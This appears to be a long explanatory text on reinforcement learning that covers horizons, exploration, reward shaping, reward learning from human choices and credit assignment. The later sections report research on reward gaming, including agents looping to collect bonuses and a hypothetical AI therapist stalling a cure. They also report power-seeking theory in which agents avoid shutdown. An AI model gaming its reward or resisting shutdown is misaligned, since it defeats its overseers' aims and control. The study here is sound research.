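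Language models can make the same mistake when they act over many steps. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks, giving it one reward per task based on the outcome. They scored the model from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is a result no better than a simple default policy's. In one test, the model had to buy items in each of seven periods from a shared budget. Before training, it looked for the best combination in each period separately, spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods, and scored 0. After training, it worked out a single plan for all seven periods and scored 1.

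Shen and colleagues chose that pair of runs as an illustration, but the averages show the same pattern. Across five types of task, including some the model had not trained on, the mean score rose from 0.204 to 0.815. The untrained model already scored 0.962 when it received the same problems written out in full, so it could do the underlying mathematics. It scored only 0.231 when the researchers revealed all the hidden numbers at the start but still made it act step by step, so lack of information wasn't the main problem either. These figures, which come from one training run, suggest that most of the difficulty lay in acting step by step, when each decision restricts the later ones.

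### The horizon as a choice of objective

Whether investing is worth it depends on $\gamma$. Investing at once is worth $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and taking for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so investing is better if

$$\gamma > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Taking once and then investing doesn't change this threshold. Delaying the investment by one step gains 1 and loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the value of investing, a loss of $3\gamma$. The agent should therefore invest now if $3\gamma$ is more than 1 and keep delaying if it is less than 1.

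With $\gamma = 0.3$, for example, investing is worth about 1.29 and always taking is worth about 1.43, so an agent that takes is maximising its objective. If H gives a reward of $R$, the threshold is $1/R$, so even with $\gamma = 0.05$ the agent should invest if $R$ is more than 20.

A fixed end to the task has a similar effect. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent has $n$ steps left. Taking on every step earns $n$, while investing first earns $3(n-1)$. Investing is better with two or more steps left. On the last step the agent should take, because there is no time left to benefit from being in H. In an example from MIT's notes, an agent can reach a reward of 5 in one step or a reward of 100 in two. It should head for the 100 unless it has only one step left.

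If a task ends at a fixed time, the best action in a given state can change as that time approaches. This doesn't happen with ordinary discounting in an endless task. If we treat $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task stops at each step, the expected number of steps left is always $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the agent has been running. The best action in L is therefore the same at step 1,000 as at step 0.

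That expected lifetime is one reason researchers use $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a rough measure of the horizon. In the two-state problem, this measure is exact. Suppose H gives a reward of $R$, with $R$ above 1. With a fixed end and no discounting, investing is worthwhile when $n > R/(R-1)$, where $n$ is the number of steps left. With discounting, it is worthwhile when $\gamma > 1/R$, which is the same as $1/(1-\gamma) > R/(R-1)$. If $R$ is 1.2, an agent without discounting should invest when it has more than 6 steps left, and an agent with discounting should invest when $\gamma$ is above 0.833, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 6.

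In other problems the measure is only approximate, because discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually and never to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. A reward of 100 that is fifteen steps away still adds about 20.6 to the return, which may be enough to decide between two actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a more exact measure, the **effective horizon**, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight. This is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up, or 29 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

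OpenAI tested different horizons in OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each step lasted 0.133 seconds of game time, so a discount factor of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about three minutes. The team took an agent trained with that horizon and continued training it with several other horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains got smaller. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount factor of $1 - 1/6300$, or about 14 minutes, and explains that this shifts the weight from short-term gains such as kills to destroying towers and winning.

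Raising $\gamma$ can also change behaviour abruptly. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a planning program that could follow a short-sighted policy, collecting 4 points at every step for a total of 792, or a far-sighted policy that earned 33,000 in total. For $\gamma$ up to 0.4, the program followed the short-sighted policy exactly. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, and from 0.6 upwards it earned the 33,000.

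A higher $\gamma$ doesn't always favour the action with the later reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand branch gives successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. Suppose the left-hand branch gives a single immediate reward of 5. The right-hand branch is then better only if $\gamma$ is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it the loss that follows nearly cancels out the gain.

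The claim that an agent "must" consider later reward therefore holds only if the designer wants a high return and has chosen a discount factor $\gamma$ or an end point that gives later rewards enough weight. Neither the environment nor the rewards determine that choice. Two designers could build the same robot with the same rewards, choose different values of $\gamma$, and both be right to want different behaviour from it.

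A designer may also have good reason to train with a shorter horizon than the one they care about. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that plan with a model of the environment estimated from limited data. With little data, the agent may do better, even by the designer's longer-term standard, if it plans with a lower $\gamma$, and the best $\gamma$ rises as the data increase. The designer can also keep the short horizon and reward the agent directly for useful intermediate steps, which is known as reward shaping.

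### Paying for information

An agent's situation also includes what it knows. Sutton and Barto's idea of a state is broad enough to include being unsure where an object is. An action can therefore lead to a better state without changing anything in the outside world, if the agent learns something that helps it choose better.

To put this in the Bellman equation, let $k$ stand for everything the agent has observed so far in the episode, including its own actions and rewards. Then

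$$V^*(k) = \max_a \Big[\, r(k,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(k') \mid k,a] \Big]$$

where $k'$ is $k$ plus whatever the agent observes after taking action $a$. This is why greedy choices can fail even in a bandit problem if the agent doesn't yet know what each action pays. Trying an advertisement has no effect on which page comes next, but it does affect what the system knows when that page arrives.

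*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed early on that a neural network could learn to give up immediate reward for information. The network was tested on a bandit problem with 11 actions, called "arms" after the arms of slot machines. One of the first ten arms was the target and gave a reward of 5, while the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target. Each episode lasted five pulls, and the target changed at random between episodes.

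At the start of an episode, a blind guess among the first ten arms yields an average reward of $(5 + 9 \times 1)/10 = 1.4$. The informative arm yields only 0.55 on average, and never more than 1. But an agent that pulls it first can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the other arms one by one, and stays with the target if it finds it, averages a total of only 11.

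The network had a memory that carried over from one pull to the next, and it received its previous action and reward as inputs. Wang and colleagues trained it over many episodes with a discount factor of 0.8, then froze its weights and tested it on new episodes. It pulled the informative arm once, then the target arm for the rest of the episode. Because its weights were frozen, it must have used its memory to remember which arm was the target.

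Two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, did worse. Thompson sampling draws a possible target at random from its current probability distribution and pulls the arm that would be best if that target were the true one. The informative arm is not the best arm for any target, so Thompson sampling never pulls it. UCB tried every arm once, continuing even after it had found the target.

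The experiment was small, and the informative arm was in the same place in every episode, so the network had many chances to learn its use. The result also depends on the discount factor, because blind guessing would have been the better policy with a value below about 0.22. A chatbot faces a similar trade-off when it can ask a clarifying question before it answers.

The horizon matters even more when a good decision requires several observations. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents, one that counts only reward and one that also gives credit for reducing uncertainty. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the two behaved identically, making about two observations in a bandit task and six in a diagnosis task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent that gave credit for reducing uncertainty succeeded 22 percentage points more often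 in the bandit task and 7 points more often in the diagnosis task. In a simpler task with only one way to observe, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor.

A model can also gather too much information. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, a language model could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. Both the untrained and the trained model soon found the option they eventually chose, which was worth about 93. The untrained model went on to inspect all 14 at a total cost of 134, and so lost about 41 overall. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and came out about 66 ahead. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) proposes estimating how likely the different possibilities are and giving a language model these estimates along with the task, so that it can weigh the cost of exploring further against the expected benefit.

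An agent trained on its total reward may not learn to give up immediate reward for information, even when doing so would raise that total. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) tested the approach Wang and colleagues helped introduce on a bandit problem in which one arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms gave 0 on average, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. The best strategy over 100 pulls was to look for a better arm and then stay with it. In four of five training runs, the network learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling.

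Norman and Clune attribute this failure to early training, when the network can't yet reliably use what it discovers, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then makes exploration less likely, and without exploring, the network never learns to use what it might find. When they cut the safe arm's reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, the same method did well.

The same problem arose in a grid of hidden rewards and penalties that stayed in place from one episode to the next. Stepping on an unexplored reward location lost the agent 1 point on average. A third of these locations were good, with an average reward of 1 point. Exploring a location therefore added about a third of a point, on average, to each later episode, provided the agent went back to it if it was good. Exploration increased total reward only if the agent reliably returned to the good locations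 more than three times.

Norman and Clune's solution was to train two policies. The first is trained to maximise reward in a single episode, using whatever information it has. The second explores, and its training depends only on how well the first policy does afterwards. After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to the first policy. This raised the average total reward in the bandit problem to 127.7. But each round of exploration is evaluated only by the first policy's reward in the next episode, so the method can miss exploration that becomes useful only after more exploration. Norman and Clune suggest counting the rewards from all later episodes that use the first policy, with weights like those in a discounted return.

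## Telling a means from an end in the reward

A chess player cares about keeping the queen only because it helps to win the game. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, treats chess as a case where a designer can write the reward down exactly: 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position. The reward of a state is what the state is worth in itself, while its value also counts the later rewards it leads to. Capturing the opponent's queen brings no reward, but it leads to a position with a high value because a player who is a queen ahead usually wins.

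A reward that comes only at the end of the game gives the agent little to learn from. An agent that starts by moving at random may play many games before it wins one, and even then it receives a single reward for dozens of moves. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, explains that early feedback matters because it gets an agent to try promising behaviour soon. Designers may therefore want to reward useful intermediate steps, such as capturing the queen.

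This practice, reward shaping, takes its name from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, later for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Once the dog learns a step, the trainer can stop rewarding that step. Parr doubts that designers can keep adjusting a robot's reward this way. If the reward stays fixed, the robot can keep earning reward by walking into the closet.

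### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

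Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between neighbouring positions, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. Rewards are not discounted, so riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 97.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three moves along the row towards the goal. The direct ride now earns 106. But moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always increase its total by going back and forth once more before it finishes.

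With a bonus below 2, this loop would lose reward and the agent would ride to the goal. But the safe size depends on the task's other rewards, and Parr calls balancing them tricky in practice. In his example, a robot footballer given a bonus for getting the ball "vibrates" against it to touch it repeatedly and never tries to score.

### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its **potential**, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

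$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A move forward adds 3 to the reward, and a move back subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore still gives −2, as it did without the potentials. Every route to the goal gains the same 9 in total, however many detours it includes.

The same cancellation happens in any task. If the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the discounted sum of the added terms is

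$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For example, the first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the last term, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

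If episodes end, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ doesn't vanish, and it may depend on where and when the agent finishes. Giving every end state a potential of 0 removes this problem. Klassen's goal can have a potential of 9 because it is the only ending and there is no discounting.

For single actions, the result is

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the values of any policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it.

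Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that don't have this form. They also proved that the form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task, because any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some MDP. A designer who knows the task has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to all reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

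A potential can also reward subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, which Klassen describes, an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole journey. The state included which flags the agent already had, so the agent couldn't earn the same increase twice.

### A potential that makes greed work

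The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the two-state problem from the previous section, $\gamma$ is 0.9, L has a value of 27 and H a value of 30. Using these values as potentials changes the rewards as follows.

| State and action | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, take | 1 | 0.9 × 27 − 27 = −2.7 | −1.7 |
| L, invest | 0 | 0.9 × 30 − 27 = 0 | 0 |
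| H, take | 3 | 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 | 0 |

A greedy learner in L now compares −1.7 for taking with 0 for investing, so it invests. The −1.7 is what the agent loses by taking once before it invests. In general, the shaped reward for an action is $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. This reward already accounts for the future, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

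In practice the potential is a guess at $V^*$, because a designer who already had $V^*$ could work out the best actions from it without training the agent. For a robot crossing a grid, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, adjusted for moves that sometimes fail. A bad guess can make the agent waste time exploring the wrong places, but it can't change which policy is optimal.

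Parr cites a result by Wiewiora that explains why a badly chosen potential does only limited damage. Adding a potential has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of zero, and experience can correct a starting estimate. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the size of the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Adding a constant $c$ to every potential leaves the differences between states unchanged but lowers every added term by $(1-\gamma)c$. They derive how to use this shift to make shaping more effective.

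### Mixing value into the reward

A designer who pays an agent for being in a useful state, and doesn't charge it for leaving, has put some of the state's value into its reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much harm a small amount of this can do. Their example has three states:

- The **common state** has a reward of 0. If the agent chooses "move", it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise remains in the common state.
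- The **instrumental goal** has a reward of −1, and "move" leads from there to the terminal goal.
- The **terminal goal** has a large reward $M$. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

The agent can also choose "stay" in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but it can't remain at the terminal goal. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting.

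With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, the best policy always moves. It spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. A round therefore takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

An undiscounted sum of rewards would grow without limit here, so we define a state's value as the total reward the agent can expect from it, after subtracting the average of 0.97 at every step. Only differences between states matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The instrumental goal then has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The instrumental goal itself gives a reward of −1, but its value is high because the agent has finished the long wait and is one step away from a reward of 100.

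Marklund and colleagues call the reward that the agent is trained on a proxy, $\hat r$. It **conflates** reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. They call $\beta$ the degree of conflation. The table shows the average proxy reward of two policies for several values of $\beta$, and the true average reward of whichever one scores higher.

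| $\beta$ | Proxy average: stay at instrumental goal | Proxy average: always move | True average of the higher-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 1.02 | −1 |

The switch happens at $\beta \approx 0.0203$. An agent that perfectly maximises a proxy made of 97% true reward and 3% value gets the lowest possible true reward.

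A rough calculation shows why so little is enough. Staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of about $\beta M - 1$ per step. Moving on earns about $\epsilon M$ per step, because the agent can reach the terminal goal only rarely. Staying therefore earns more when $\beta$ is above about $\epsilon + 1/M$, which is 0.02 here. This threshold falls towards zero as $M$ rises and $\epsilon$ falls.

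Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however small, the policy that is best by the proxy has a true average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof uses $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. With $M = 100$, these conditions cover only degrees of conflation above 0.3, so the direct calculation gives a much stronger result for these numbers.

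The same values are harmless when used as potentials. Reaching the instrumental goal would then add 97.06 to the reward, moving on to the terminal goal would add another 1.97, and returning to the common state would subtract 99.03, so the changes would sum to zero over each round. Staying at the instrumental goal would leave the potential unchanged, so the agent would still receive −1 for every step it stayed.

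Marklund and colleagues draw a similar contrast with work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is shown in the last column of the two-state table. Using the advantage as the reward preserves the best policies, whereas using $V^*$ can lead to the worst one. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

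### Learning a reward from people's choices

Designers often learn a reward from people instead of writing it by hand. In a method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and chooses one. A model then learns rewards that predict these choices. The method assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, so that the probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

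$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t) - \sum_{t} r(s'_t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

People choose partly based on what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice alone doesn't show which. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often, and in the second it would look for a healthier ice cream.

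Van Roy gives the example of a robot that moves around a grid with a treasure in one corner, where every other square has a reward of 0. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, the formula implies that people are indifferent between them. Real people would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer, and a model that fits their choices would then assign a higher reward to squares near the treasure.

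Marklund and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. They considered pairs of single-step clips that start from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. Because the reward model has no term for value, it can match the choices only by treating this difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals $V^*$ plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$).

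In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward would get about 97 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 1.9 for always moving, so it would stay. The terminal goal doesn't need a large reward for this to happen. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough.

Longer clips include more of the actual reward, so the model learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but their theorem covers only single-step comparisons. As a possible remedy, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that the formula include the value of the end state, so that both reward and value are learned from the choices. Separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, though, and in the three-state example a small remaining error can cause the failure.

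### When the mixture does harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average. The two-state problem has neither property, because H has both the highest reward and the highest value, and the agent can stay there forever. The agent would still invest if its reward were 30 per step in H and 27 in L.

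The video game Montezuma's Revenge gives a likely real case. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a reward learned from people, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep returning to that rung, while completing the level would have ended the game. A video of the run shows a high learned reward as the agent moves up the ladder, which led Marklund and colleagues to suspect conflation, though they did not measure its degree. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

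They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward learned from professional therapists' transcripts would probably give credit for the short periods. Curing a patient ends the treatment, so a system that maximised this reward might keep asking for one minute and never move on. The developer could fix that fault, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

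Marklund and colleagues proved their main theorem only for the three-state example and left a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of $r$ and $V^*$. The two properties therefore suggest where trouble is likely, but we can't use the theorem to estimate how often it occurs.

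In one of their examples, a person wants an agent to shut itself down, and a conflated reward gives it points for each step towards doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting points. This differs from the more familiar argument that an agent avoids shutdown because staying on is a means to almost any end.

### States that are useful under many rewards

The value of a state depends on the reward function, but some states have a high value under many different reward functions. A charged battery helps a robot collect cans, deliver post or guard a door. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of such states. They define the "power" of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there across a range of reward functions $R$:

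$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total to an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two draws.

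Their theorems concern which actions are optimal. For example, an agent at a fork can go left to room A, or go right and choose between rooms B and C. It can't come back, and it maximises its average reward, so in the long run only the room where it settles matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms. Going left is optimal in the two that put the 3 in room A, and going right is optimal in the other four.

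Left can never be the better choice more often than right, whatever the rewards are. If left is strictly better, A has a higher reward than B and C, so swapping the rewards of A and B makes right strictly better. Turner and colleagues use "most" in the same sense when they say that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions. They show that, across all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to different states, the action with more options is better at least as often as it is worse.

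Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for all discount factors, but it requires the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after the other, with only the states relabelled. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Another version applies to many more environments because it compares only the states or cycles in which the agent could end up, but it assumes that the agent maximises its average reward, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$.

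It follows that, for any given state, the best policy under most reward functions doesn't settle there if there are others to choose from. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but ignoring its usual score. If a ghost catches the player, only a "game over" screen remains, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions, it is therefore better not to die immediately.

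This tendency depends on the horizon. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next state's reward counts. In the paper's example of a fork, left and right are then equally likely to be best if all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution.

"Most" here means most reassignments of the rewards, counted equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If a designer gave the shutdown state the highest reward, the best policy would be to shut down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems also assume a finite MDP in which the agent observes the whole state, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry they need. Gaining power isn't always worthwhile either, and in one of the paper's environments it is a detour for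 most reward functions.

These results describe optimal policies, which training seldom produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other decision procedures, provided that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to trained agents only "insofar as" their policies optimise the reward they were trained on. Norman and Clune's network usually did not fully optimise its reward, because it settled for the safe arm when exploring would have earned more.

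## How a learner finds actions that pay off later

A learning agent usually can't solve the Bellman equation because it doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. It has only a record of its observations, actions and rewards, and that record doesn't show which action led to a reward. For example, a chess program can win a game despite making several mistakes, and the reward for winning doesn't identify them.

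In 1961 Marvin Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Researchers call this the **credit assignment problem**. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes six later restatements and finds that they agree in substance, but the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit. Most algorithms instead use an action's value or its **advantage**, which is that value minus the average value of acting in the same state.

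An agent can learn from delayed rewards by estimating values, by adjusting its policy directly, or by learning a model of the environment and planning with it.

### Correcting one estimate with the next

The obvious way to estimate a value is to wait until the episode ends and average the returns. **Temporal-difference learning** makes a correction after every step instead. Let $V(s)$ be the agent's current estimate of a state's value. Before a step, the estimate of the return is $V(s_t)$. After the step, the agent has received $r_t$ and reached a state with its own estimate, so $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is a slightly better-informed estimate of the same return. The difference between the two is the **temporal-difference error**:

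$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive error means the step went better than expected, so the algorithm raises $V(s_t)$ a little. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another **bootstrapping**.

Christopher Watkins introduced **Q-learning**, which does the same for action values, in the PhD thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). After each step, the algorithm makes this change:

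$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards its target. The target, $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$, is the right side of the Bellman equation for action values, with one observed step in place of the average over all possible steps. The target uses the best action in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Q-learning can therefore learn about the best policy from the behaviour of a different policy, including behaviour recorded earlier.

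The two-state problem shows how a delayed reward changes a choice. An agent in L can take a reward of 1 or invest to reach H. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. The task is endless, so an episode here is a stretch of it, after which the agent is put back in L. In episode 1 the agent takes in L, invests, and then takes in H. In episode 2 it invests immediately.

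| Episode | State and action | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, take | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | L, invest | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | H, take | 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | L, invest | 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0 | 0.675 |

The estimate for investing did not rise in episode 1, even though a reward of 3 followed, because the estimate for H was still 0 at the time of the update. That reward raised only the estimate for taking in H. When the agent invested again, H had an estimate of 1.5, so the estimate for investing rose to 0.675, above the 0.5 for taking, even though investing itself brought a reward of 0 both times.

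The estimate of 0.675 is far below the true value of 27, but the agent can choose well as long as its estimates rank the actions correctly. If it keeps trying every action, the estimates approach 30 for taking in H, 27 for investing and 25.3 for taking in L.

Value moves back through the states slowly. In a corridor that takes ten steps to walk, with a single reward of 1 on the last step, the first walk changes only the estimate for the tenth step, and the second also changes the estimate for the ninth. With the same learning rate and discount factor, the estimate for the first step stays at 0 for nine walks and is about 0.0004 after the tenth.

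Even so, the method had an early success with delayed reward. In his introduction to a 1992 journal issue on reinforcement learning, Sutton reported that Gerald Tesauro's temporal-difference program played backgammon as well as expert humans and significantly better than the previous champion program.

### Sending credit back further

An **eligibility trace** lets one reward change the estimates for many earlier actions at once. The algorithm keeps a number $e(s,a)$ for each state and action. It sets this number to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state, and multiplies it by $\gamma\lambda$ on every later step. Each temporal-difference error then changes all the estimates in proportion to their traces:

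$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s,a)$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, only the latest action gets credit, as before. With $\lambda = 1$, the result is close to learning from whole returns.

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a trace shrinks to 0.72 of its size at each step. In episode 1, the reward of 3 in H produces an error of 3. The trace for investing is then 0.72, so its estimate rises immediately by 0.5 × 3 × 0.72 = 1.08. However, the estimate for taking in L also rises, from 0.5 to about 1.28, because the agent did that one step before investing and the trace hasn't fully faded. Taking in L delayed the 3 and did nothing to earn it. If the agent invests at the start of episode 2 and then takes in H, the estimate for investing reaches 2.24 and passes the estimate for taking in L.

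Another way to shorten the chain is an **n-step return**, which uses $n$ observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With $n = 10$, the reward at the end of the corridor affects the estimate for the first step after a single walk. But the target now includes whatever the agent did next, even if that was a mistake. Suppose a recording shows an agent taking twice in L, and all later estimates are exact. The two-step target for the first action is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 27 = 23.77. The correct value is 25.3, because a good agent would invest on the second step.

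### Raising the probability of what paid

Instead of estimating values and choosing the highest, an algorithm can change the policy itself. In Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, the agent acts, and training then raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. For a policy with weights $\theta$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

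The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. A policy tries its preferred actions more often, and the logarithm corrects for the extra updates those actions would otherwise get.

Judging actions by return instead of immediate reward can change which one looks better. In a two-step episode of the two-state problem, with no discounting, suppose the agent is equally likely to take or invest whenever it is in L. If it takes first, it gets 1 and then either 1 or 0, for an average return of 1.5. If it invests first, it gets 0 and then 3, for a return of 3. Taking is better by 1 in immediate reward, but investing is better by 1.5 in average return.

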